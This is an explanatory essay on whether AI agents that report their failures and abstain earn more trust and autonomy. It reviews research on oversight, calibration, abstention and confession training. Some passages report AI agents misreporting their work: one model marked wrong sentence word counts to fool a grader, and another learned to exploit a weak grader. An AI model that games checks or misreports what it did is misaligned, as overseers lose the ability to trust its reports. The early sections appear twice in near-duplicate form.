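# Whether honest, self-limiting AI agents end up with more autonomy because people trust them more

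## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, without a human choosing each step. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with tools that let it act, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. There is no settled definition. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define an agent as software that can make plans to fit a context its programmers could not predict. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, prefer a sliding scale, on which a system ranks higher the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the better it adapts, and the less direct supervision it needs.

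Programming was an early use for agents. A programmer might install a coding agent on her work computer and type "fix the login bug". The agent reads files, edits them and runs tests, but at first it asks for her approval before every command. She reads the command, which may list a folder's contents or delete the folder, and answers yes or no.

Her approvals are one form of human oversight, which covers every means by which people monitor, check, interrupt or overrule an automated system. Approving each command is in principle about as strict as oversight gets, but it becomes less strict in practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Shavit and colleagues raise the same danger when they ask how to keep approvals from becoming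 a "rubber stamp". Because the prompts bore her and slow her down, the programmer has a motive to relax her oversight that has nothing to do with the agent's merits.

After a few weeks she changes the settings so that the agent can read files and run tests without asking, but still needs her approval to install new software. Some months later it works through a list of bugs overnight, and she reads its summary in the morning. Each change is an act of delegation, in which she hands the agent a task or decision that used to be hers. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that delegation also gives the agent a good deal of discretion, because a short instruction leaves it to decide how to do the work and how to report on it. They cite an Anthropic analysis in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task rose from 27% to 39% between January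 and August 2025.

An agent's autonomy is what it may do without approval. It can be measured by the range of tasks, the permissions the agent holds, how long it runs, and how rarely anyone checks it. These can vary separately. For example, an agent that runs all night inside a sealed copy of the code has a long running time but few permissions. In a 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues sort agents by how control is divided between people and the system. With an ordinary multi-step agent, people decide which functions exist, and the system selects which of them to use, when and how. At the top of the scale, the model writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance. A coding agent also writes and runs code, so it stays below that level largely because of the limits its user leaves in place. Mitchell and colleagues' central claim is that risk grows with the control a user gives up.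 They base this on a review of research and product descriptions and do not measure accidents.

Trust is a person's expectation that the agent will do what she wants when she cannot fully check. Delegation is the act of handing the agent a task, and a person can trust an agent without delegating to it. The programmer, for example, may be confident that the agent's database script is correct but still run it herself because her employer bars agents from the live database. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that people decided how much to trust it task by task. They seemed to withdraw trust for actions that were irreversible and visible to outsiders. The study also describes "delegation regret", the dissatisfaction of users whose agent produced nothing incorrect but did more than they had meant to authorise.

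Trust can also be justified or excessive. Suppose the programmer stops rerunning the tests because, in two hundred logged cases, the agent said they had passed and was right. Her trust is justified, at least for that kind of statement. Suppose instead that she sees the agent frankly admit to small bugs and infers that it would also admit to deleting the wrong records. That trust is excessive, because she has no evidence about how the agent reports deleted records.

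### Erratic agents, coherent agents and the case for reliability

Behind the argument about honest agents lies a dispute over how AI systems fail. Much of the worry in AI safety concerns misalignment: a very capable system that steadily pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure how much of the error in existing models looks like that, and how much is plain inconsistency. They put each question or task to a model at least 30 times and split the error in two:

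Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, so it measures mistakes that recur. Variance is how widely individual attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence, the paper's term for the share of total error that comes from variance, runs from 0, where every mistake repeats, to 1, where no mistake is consistent. For coding, the researchers used SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public software projects, and recorded which of a task's tests each attempt passed.

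The share of variance in the errors grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because long tasks also tend to be hard, the researchers compared attempts at the same task and found that those with more actions than the median varied more. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of variance stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. In a shorter summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of goals the models weren't trained to have.

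Critics dispute that last step. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score close to 1, yet it would rarely err and could still pursue a harmful goal competently. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not provide enough evidence to establish the paper's conclusion. In a reply under RobertM's piece, the paper's side conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially that of superintelligent systems, and that "coherence" had been a confusing word for consistency across repeated attempts. The remaining finding is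 narrower but still useful. Models from mid-2025 made less repeatable errors on longer runs, which is weak evidence about the systems that people fear most.

If agents fail erratically, the natural remedy is to make them reliable, which raises a second worry. An agent that can keep track of its task beyond a thousand steps is more useful for every purpose, including bad ones. RobertM observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already put considerable effort into systems that reliably solve very hard problems over long periods. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a related "relative progress problem". Work that gets AI systems to do what their developers intend also makes them more useful, and useful systems earn money for the next round of training and attract competitors.

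How much reliability research improves safety depends on how companies decide when to release a product. If they release as soon as reliability reaches a fixed level, better methods lead to an earlier release but not a more reliable product. If they weigh reliability against speed and price, users get part of the improvement. Neither rule is likely to fit every company, and much of the disagreement over reliability research is about which rule better describes what companies do.

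One reply to the worry is that researchers could leave competence (the share of tasks an agent completes correctly) alone and work only on oversight-friendly reliability, which makes an agent easier to supervise. The coding agent would hand back the payment module when it is likely to get it wrong (abstention), attach 80% confidence to fixes of which 80% turn out to work (calibration), and state in its morning summary that it skipped two tests (a failure report). It would fix no more bugs than before, but its user would learn sooner where the bad fixes are. This separation is at least conceivable in practice, since *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores several aspects of reliability separately from accuracy and finds that 24 months of large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

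### Four premises

The argument against this reply grants that honest, self-limiting agents are easier to supervise. It then asks what the supervisors do next.

1. Honest failure reports and abstention raise people's trust in an agent.
2. Greater trust widens the agent's autonomy.
3. Wider autonomy exposes people to failures that honest reports do not catch.
4. The harm from this added exposure exceeds the harm that the honest reports prevent.

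Premise 1 is a claim about psychology, and it could be false. A programmer who reads three mornings in a row that the agent could not fix the bug and broke something else may decide that the agent is bad. Shavit and colleagues expect that showing users an agent's reasoning will help them spot errors and create trust "when deserved", but their white paper offers this as a design principle without testing it.

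Cause and effect complicate premise 2. The programmer may loosen the settings because the agent has earned her confidence, because she is tired of clicking, or because her manager wants the work sooner. Only autonomy she would not have granted without the honest reports counts against those reports.

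## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, without a human choosing each step. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with tools that let the model act, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The term has no settled definition. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on whether the software can make plans that fit a context its programmers could not predict. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, uses a sliding scale instead. A system ranks higher the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the better it adapts, and the less direct supervision it needs.

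Programming was an early use for agents. Suppose a programmer installs a coding agent on her work computer and types "fix the login bug". The agent reads files, edits them and runs tests, but at first it needs her approval before every command. She reads the command, which may list a folder's contents or delete the folder, and approves or rejects it.

Her approvals are one form of human oversight, a term that covers every means by which people monitor, check, interrupt or overrule an automated system. Approving each command is in principle about as strict as oversight gets, but it becomes less effective in practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Shavit and colleagues raise the same danger when they ask how to keep approvals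 from becoming a "rubber stamp". Because the prompts bore the programmer and slow her down, she has a motive to relax her oversight that is unrelated to the agent's merits.

After a few weeks she changes the settings. The agent may now read files and run tests without asking, but it still needs her approval to install new software. Some months later it works through a list of bugs overnight, and she reads its summary in the morning. In each case she is delegating, which means handing the agent a task or decision that used to be hers. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that delegation also gives the agent a good deal of discretion, because a short instruction leaves it to decide how to do the work and how to report on it. The paper cites an Anthropic analysis that found users delegated a task in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% in August 2025.

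An agent's autonomy is what it may do without approval, measured by the range of its tasks, the permissions it holds, how long it runs, and how rarely anyone checks it. These measures can vary separately. For example, an agent that runs all night inside a sealed copy of the code has a long running time but few permissions. In their 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues sort agents by who controls what. With an ordinary multi-step agent, people decide which functions exist, and the system decides which of them to use, when and how. At the top of the scale, the model writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance. A coding agent also writes and runs code, so it stays below the top level largely because of the limits its user leaves in place. The paper's central claim is that risk grows with the control a user gives up, based on a review of research and product descriptions rather than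 a count of accidents.

Trust is a person's expectation that the agent will do what she wants when she cannot fully check. Delegation is an act, so she can trust the agent without delegating to it. The programmer, for example, may be confident that the agent's database script is correct and still run it herself because her employer bars agents from the live database. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that people decided how much to trust it task by task. They seemed to withdraw trust from actions that were irreversible and visible to outsiders. The study also describes "delegation regret", the dissatisfaction of users whose agent did more than they had meant to authorise, even when its output contained no mistakes.

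Trust can also be justified or excessive. Suppose the programmer stops rerunning the tests because, in two hundred logged cases, the agent's statement that the tests passed was true. Her trust is justified, at least for that kind of statement. Suppose instead that she notices that the agent freely admits small bugs, and infers that it would be equally frank about having deleted the wrong records. She has no evidence about deleted records, so her trust is excessive.

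### Erratic agents, coherent agents and the case for reliability

Behind the argument about honest agents lies a dispute over how AI systems fail. Much of the worry in AI safety concerns misalignment: a very capable system that steadily pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure how much of the error in existing models looks like that, and how much is plain inconsistency. They put each question or task to a model at least 30 times and split the error in two:

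Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, so it measures recurring mistakes. Variance is how widely individual attempts scatter around that average. The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, where every mistake repeats, to 1, where every mistake is inconsistent. For coding, the researchers used SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public software projects, and recorded which tests each attempt passed.

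The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Because long tasks also tend to be hard, the researchers compared attempts at the same task, and the share was again larger in attempts that took more actions than the median. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of variance stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a shorter summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for.

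Critics dispute that last step. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score close to 1, yet it would rarely err and could still pursue a harmful goal competently. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are also consistent with conclusions other than the paper's. A reply from the paper's side, posted under RobertM's piece, conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially that of superintelligent systems, and that "coherence" was a confusing word for consistency across repeated attempts. The narrower finding that mid-2025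 models made less repeatable errors in longer runs still stands and is useful, but it is weak evidence about the systems that people fear most.

If agents fail erratically, the natural remedy is to make them reliable, but an agent that can stay on task beyond a thousand steps is more useful for every purpose, including bad ones. RobertM observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already put considerable effort into building systems that reliably solve very hard problems over long periods. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a related "relative progress problem". Work that gets AI systems to do what their developers intend also makes them more useful, and useful systems earn money for further training and attract competitors.

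How much reliability research improves safety then depends on how companies decide when to release a product. If they release it as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability, better methods make the release earlier but the product no more reliable. If they weigh reliability against speed and price, users get part of the improvement. Neither rule is likely to fit every company, and much of the disagreement over reliability research is about which rule better describes how companies behave.

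One reply to the worry is that researchers could work only on oversight-friendly reliability, the kind that makes an agent easier to supervise, and leave alone raw competence, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly. The coding agent would then hand back the payment module when it is likely to get it wrong (abstention), attach 80% confidence to fixes of which 80% work (calibration), and state in its morning summary that it skipped two tests (a failure report). It need not fix more bugs than before, but its user would learn sooner which fixes are bad. This separation seems feasible. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores several aspects of reliability apart from accuracy, and finds that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid gains in capability.

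### Four premises

Opponents of this reply can grant that honest, self-limiting agents are easier to supervise. Their objection concerns what the supervisors do next.

1. Honest failure reports and abstention raise people's trust in an agent.
2. Greater trust widens the agent's autonomy.
3. Wider autonomy exposes people to failures that honest reports do not catch.
4. The harm from this added exposure exceeds the harm that the honest reports prevent.

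Premise 1 is a claim about psychology and could be false. A programmer whose agent reports three mornings in a row that it could not fix the bug and broke something else may decide that the agent is bad. In their white paper, Shavit and colleagues expect that showing users an agent's reasoning will help them spot errors and create trust "when deserved", but they present this as a design principle and do not test it.

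The difficulty with premise 2 is establishing cause and effect. The programmer may loosen the settings because the agent has earned her confidence, because she is tired of clicking, or because her manager wants the work sooner. Honest reporting causes only the added autonomy that she would have withheld from a less honest agent, so only that autonomy counts against it. The added autonomy may also be limited to certain tasks. If people set their trust task by task, as the students in *Assistant or Actor?* did, good reports about test runs will earn the agent more freedom with tests but perhaps no more with the live database.

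Premise 3 rests on the fact that an honest agent can report only the failures it recognises. Suppose the coding agent mistakes a table of customer records for leftover test data, deletes it overnight, and reports that it has cleared out the test data. The report is honest but wrong. When the programmer still approved every command, she might have stopped the deletion. Rabanser and colleagues argue more generally that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output before anything takes effect, but still be unacceptable as an autonomous system.

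Mittal and colleagues identified 23 categories of AI agent failure from 163,487 Reddit posts, including agents misrepresenting what they did. They then asked 73 experienced users to rate concrete scenarios. The failures these users rated most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice, though the researchers did not test whether users would actually notice them.

Premise 3 does not depend on whether agents fail erratically or coherently. If they fail erratically, one successful run is a poor guide to the next, and Hägele and colleagues note that repeating a task to average out the errors is impractical where actions cannot be undone. If they fail coherently, by pursuing the wrong goal, good reliability scores offer little protection. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while its goals conflict with what the user intends.

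### The weak and the strong conclusion

Premises 1 to 3 support the weak conclusion that anyone who claims the oversight benefit of honest reports must also count the adoption effect. The oversight benefit is the harm avoided because supervisors learn of failures earlier or more often. The adoption effect is the added exposure to harm when people use a more trusted agent more widely and check it less. The strong conclusion, that work on honest and self-limiting agents is harmful on balance, also requires premise 4.

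Whether better reporting reduces the total damage to a user depends on how much more unsupervised work she gives the agent in response. Suppose an agent used to report none of its failures and now reports nine in ten, that reported failures do no damage, and that unreported ones all do the same amount. The total damage falls to a fifth of what it was if she gives the agent twice as much unsupervised work, but doubles if she gives it twenty times as much.

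Premise 4 also needs to explain why people would widen autonomy past the point where it does more good than harm. If every loss fell on the programmer herself, and she judged the risks correctly, she would have no reason to. Guest and colleagues offer two possible explanations, both written about AI companies and regulators. One is the "dangerous valley", a range of alignment in which releasing a system is worthwhile for the company but not for society, because other people bear part of the risk. A company will not release a system so badly aligned that a disaster would ruin the company too, and a very well aligned system is mostly safe to release. The programmer is in a similar position to a company in the valley when giving an agent more autonomy saves her hours of work but her employer's customers could lose their data.

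The other account is a "false sense of security", in which the people who decide on deployment believe a system is safer than it is. For the programmer, this means trusting the system too much. To address both problems, Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits, licensing and the means to withdraw a system after release. They expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall with such measures in place, so for alignment work in general they accept something like the weak conclusion and reject the strong one.

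## Which kinds of reliability help a supervisor

Reliability covers several properties of an agent, and only some help a supervisor find out which tasks went wrong. Rabanser and colleagues divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, because these concerns recur in the engineering of aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and railways. They define twelve measures of these properties, each scored from 0 to 1.

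Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Outcome consistency on one task is scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Consistent failure can help a supervisor who keeps records. If the coding agent always breaks date formats, the programmer can take those tasks back, but if it fails on different tasks each night, last week's record won't help her decide where to look. In the researchers' tests, outcome consistency was low for every model, which limits how useful such records are.

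Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions get worse. To test it, the researchers made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Robustness is mostly competence under harder conditions. For example, an agent whose search tool stops responding may get the work done by switching to another search engine. It may then note in its answer that one source was unavailable, and only that note helps the person supervising.

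Safety here means only how often an agent breaks set rules and how much harm follows when it does. Suppose two agents each get 80% of their file-management tasks right, but one fails by misnaming folders and the other by permanently deleting documents. The misnamed folders are clearly preferable, but making deletions rarer does not help a supervisor notice the ones that still happen. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

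Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. It comes closest to the kind of reliability that helps a supervisor, but it covers only the accuracy of that confidence, so abstention and failure reports need separate tests.

### Measuring an agent's confidence

Rabanser and colleagues use three measures of predictability. For calibration, they sort an agent's N tasks into groups, or bins, by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its success rate:

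Calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, s_b is the share of them that succeeded, and c_b is their average confidence. For discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence:

Discrimination = pairs in which the success had higher confidence / all success–failure pairs

Statisticians know this quantity as AUROC. A score of 0.5 is what random confidence would give. The Brier score combines both properties, using the confidence c_i on each task and its outcome y_i, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

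Brier score = 1 − (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

The usual Brier score is an error, so lower is better, but the subtraction from 1 makes higher scores better here.

Suppose two coding agents each attempt ten fixes and get seven right. Agent A states 70% confidence in every fix. Agent B states 95% for the seven correct fixes and 30% for the three incorrect ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.875 |
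| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Bad fixes caught by checking three | 0.9 on average | 3 |

Agent A's discrimination is 0.50 because the usual convention counts a tie as half a pair. Its calibration is perfect, but it gives every fix the same confidence, so a programmer with time to check three fixes has to choose them at random. Agent B's calibration is worse, but she can check the three fixes it rates at 30% and catch every bad one. Agent A's figure is still useful because it lets her expect about three bad fixes in ten, and she may decide not to hand over this kind of work at all.

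### How recent agents score

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. They also used airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, but kept only 26 of the 50 because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Such errors distort calibration in particular, because an agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

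Each agent attempted each task five times. When it had finished, the researchers showed it the record of its work and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. They chose this method because ordinary users of commercial models can do the same, but most cannot see a model's internal probabilities.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Despite the improvement on τ-bench, every agent there was still severely overconfident, and for most models, discarding low-confidence answers raised accuracy no more than discarding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models' confidence was somewhat informative about which answers were right.

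Individual results show how little a supervisor could do with these scores. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page on a Princeton website that tracks agent tests, reports accuracy of 60.3%, calibration of 0.728 and discrimination of 0.567 for the December 2025 model. That discrimination score means a randomly chosen success would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure only about 57% of the time. The model's Brier score was 0.695, on a scale where higher is better. An agent with the same accuracy that stated 60.3% confidence every time would have scored 0.76, so the model's average success rate was a better forecast than its own estimates.

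An older model did worse on all of these measures. In an earlier edition of the tracker, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 42.3%, calibration of 0.529 and discrimination of 0.421. That discrimination score means the model tended to be slightly more confident when it failed than when it succeeded. With only 26 tasks, though, small differences in discrimination are weak evidence.

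### Training agents to abstain

One reason models rarely abstain may be that tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyze ordinary right-or-wrong grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns none. Guessing is therefore the better strategy however unsure the model is, and a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, the set of real software problems. The tenth gives partial credit.

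They propose to state a confidence target t in each question's instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the target, t. With a target of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain, while one that is 90% sure expects to gain 0.6. If a model followed this rule at every target, a supervisor could choose how cautious it should be. The programmer could set 99% for the live database and 50% for rough drafts.

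Kalai and colleagues rely on this mathematics and the survey of benchmarks, and they do not compare models trained under the two kinds of grading. They also assume that each question is answered correctly, answered incorrectly or left unanswered. An agent's task is messier, because the agent may find out that it is likely to fail only after it has changed half the files.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental support. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. In one example, the model is asked how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but isn't told the dog's weight. The main measure was the share of such questions on which the model held back from a definite answer. Another language model, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, judged the responses. Larger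 models were hardly better at holding back than smaller ones.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the models they were built from and found that the extra training cut abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training targets. In another series of models, for which each stage of training was available, abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument, although Kirichenko and colleagues only hypothesize that the reward caused the drop. When one reasoning model was allowed more working, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

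These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. The more lasting finding is that the reasoning models often expressed doubts in their working but left them out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models internally register whether a problem can be solved but do not abstain when it can't. If the doubt is already there, getting a model to state it in the answer should be easier than creating it. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention by adding instructions on when to abstain, with little increase in needless abstentions, though they doubt that this fixes the underlying reasoning.

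### Rewarding honest failure reports

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report its own failures, which OpenAI tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a further instruction to write a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgements. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. Admitting a failure therefore raises the reward for the confession without lowering the reward for the answer.

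In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences even though the counts were wrong, which might fool a careless grader. The model then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the model on datasets designed to provoke rule-breaking, shortcuts and false statements. On average, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so it differs from the miss rate, which is the share of failures that go unreported. The miss rate would be 8.8% if the model broke instructions in half of all cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

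A separate experiment comes closer to measuring a miss rate. OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a weak grader that the model could fool. As the model learned to exploit the grader, the model's true accuracy fell, but by the end it confessed to nearly 100% of its violations. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, done with relatively little computation and data. The model also had nothing to gain from a clean record, but an agent might if a clean record led to more freedom.

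Almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake, so more honesty would not have exposed those failures.

### What the supervisor gains

The oversight benefit depends on how many failures the agent reports, how many of those its supervisor would have missed, and how much she can still do about them. Compared with an agent that reports nothing, it is roughly:

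Oversight benefit = F × (1 − m) × (1 − d) × a × H

F is the number of failures, m is the miss rate, and d is the share of failures the supervisor would have noticed in time anyway. H is the average harm from a failure that nobody acts on, and a is the share of that harm she can still prevent when the report arrives. Suppose the coding agent fails 40 times a month and reports three-quarters of its failures. The programmer would have noticed half of the failures herself, and each one she misses takes four hours to repair. Without reports she loses 80 hours a month. If each report arrives early enough for her to prevent three-quarters of the harm from that failure, the reports save her 45 of those hours.

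The formula assumes that the agent is equally likely to report failures she would have noticed and failures she would have missed. If it mostly reports crashed tests, which she would see anyway, the benefit is much smaller. Reports of hard-to-notice failures help her most, especially if those failures are also the most severe, as the experienced users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues believed.

The value of a warning depends on its timing. If the agent abstains before it starts, nothing has gone wrong yet, and the supervisor can do the task herself, split it up or supply missing information. A warning halfway through lets her stop the run, though she may have to undo some changes. A report after the run lets her check the work, restore a backup or warn the people affected. But if the agent has already sent a confidential file to the wrong customer, even an honest report prevents little of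 the harm.

An agent's warning before it starts a task can be as accurate as one it gives afterwards. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Despite having less information, agents tended to separate successes from failures better before starting than when reviewing the work afterwards, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Overconfidence was the larger obstacle, since some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. If such an agent handed back only the tasks where its confidence was below 50%, it would probably still attempt most of the tasks it would fail. Agents' estimates were best calibrated when they were asked to look for bugs in the work rather than to judge whether it was right.

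A supervisor does not have to rely on the agent's own confidence estimate. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) fit a simple model to features of an agent's whole run and use it to predict whether the run succeeded. Their method beat strong alternatives on calibration and discrimination across eight benchmarks. But the method needs the entire run, so the supervisor gets its estimate only after the agent has acted.

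False alarms reduce the gain. If the agent also sends the programmer 200 needless warnings a month and each takes her 15 minutes to check, she spends 50 hours on them, more than the 45 hours the reports save. She may also stop reading the warnings, as people do with approval prompts.

### Where self-knowledge becomes competence

An agent that always abstains is useless. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. An agent that hands back every task does no damage and has no failures to hide, and if it states 0% confidence each time, it is also perfectly calibrated. A test of abstention therefore also has to count the tasks the agent keeps. Agent B, from the earlier example, could hand back its three low-confidence fixes and get the remaining seven right. Agent A could only hand back three at random, and on average 70% of the rest would still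 be right.

Abstaining lowers an agent's raw competence, the share of tasks it completes correctly, only when the agent hands back a task it would have gotten right. Kirichenko and colleagues measured what share of abstentions were warranted. The share was generally high, so the models they tested erred mainly by answering when they should have abstained.

Self-knowledge can also raise competence, because an agent that detects its own error can try again. In an analysis of 2,184 agent runs presented by Kirgis (2025), agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could double-check a candidate solution. This is a correlation, and may arise partly because easy tasks are also easy to check. But a coding agent that runs its tests, sees one fail and rewrites the code clearly does better work because it detected its error.

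Higher accuracy does not necessarily make an agent better at recognizing when it may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that never failed would be perfectly calibrated if it always stated 100% confidence, but current agents are far from that point. In their tests, accuracy rose but discrimination on GAIA, meaning how well an agent's confidence separated its successes from its failures, did not. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, training that raised accuracy reduced abstention.

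This overlap weakens the proposal to improve only the kinds of reliability that help oversight and leave raw competence alone. Researchers can study self-knowledge separately, but a company whose agent can detect its own errors has a commercial reason to let it fix them. The company could also use an outside estimate, like Zhang and colleagues', to choose which runs the agent should repeat.

Retries also change which failures reach the supervisor. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and detects 32 of its 40 failures. If it reports those 32 and stops, 8 failures go unreported, a miss rate of 20%. Suppose instead that it retries those 32 tasks once, with the same chances of succeeding and of detecting a failure as before. It now succeeds on about 79 tasks and fails on 21, but leaves about half of those failures unreported. Silent failures rise from 8 to between 10 and 11 because some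 of the retries fail unnoticed. If every retry succeeded, the agent would get 92 tasks right and report none of its eight failures.

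## Whether admitting failure raises trust

According to premise 1, people trust an agent more when it reports its failures honestly and declines tasks it would fail, even though they learn of a failure from each report.

Psychologists and engineers studied trust in machines long before language models existed. Lee and See reviewed that work in *Trust in automation* (2004), covering systems such as autopilots, factory controllers and car navigation aids. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, and they argue that people base their trust on three kinds of information. Performance is what the system does, including how reliably it has done it. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. In research on trust between people, the corresponding qualities are ability,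 integrity and benevolence.

Suppose the coding agent admits in its morning summary that it could not fix the payment bug and that it skipped two tests. The admission counts against the agent on performance but in its favor on process, where Lee and See place openness. It may also help with purpose, which includes whether the trusted party has a motive to lie, although for software this question can only be about the designers' intentions. The theory therefore does not predict whether the programmer's trust rises or falls overall.

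Process trust could extend to the widest range of tasks. Lee and See describe it as trust in the agent rather than in its specific actions, so a programmer who considers an agent open may trust it with jobs it has never done for her. Their review also reports that people gave openness and consistency more weight when judging peers than when judging supervisors or subordinates. An agent that takes instructions is more like a subordinate, so its openness may count for less. But this finding comes from relations between people, and Lee and See urge caution in applying such results to machines.

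### Evidence that admissions help

The experiments closest to premise 1 are in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003). In three studies, university students looked at slides of terrain and indicated whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

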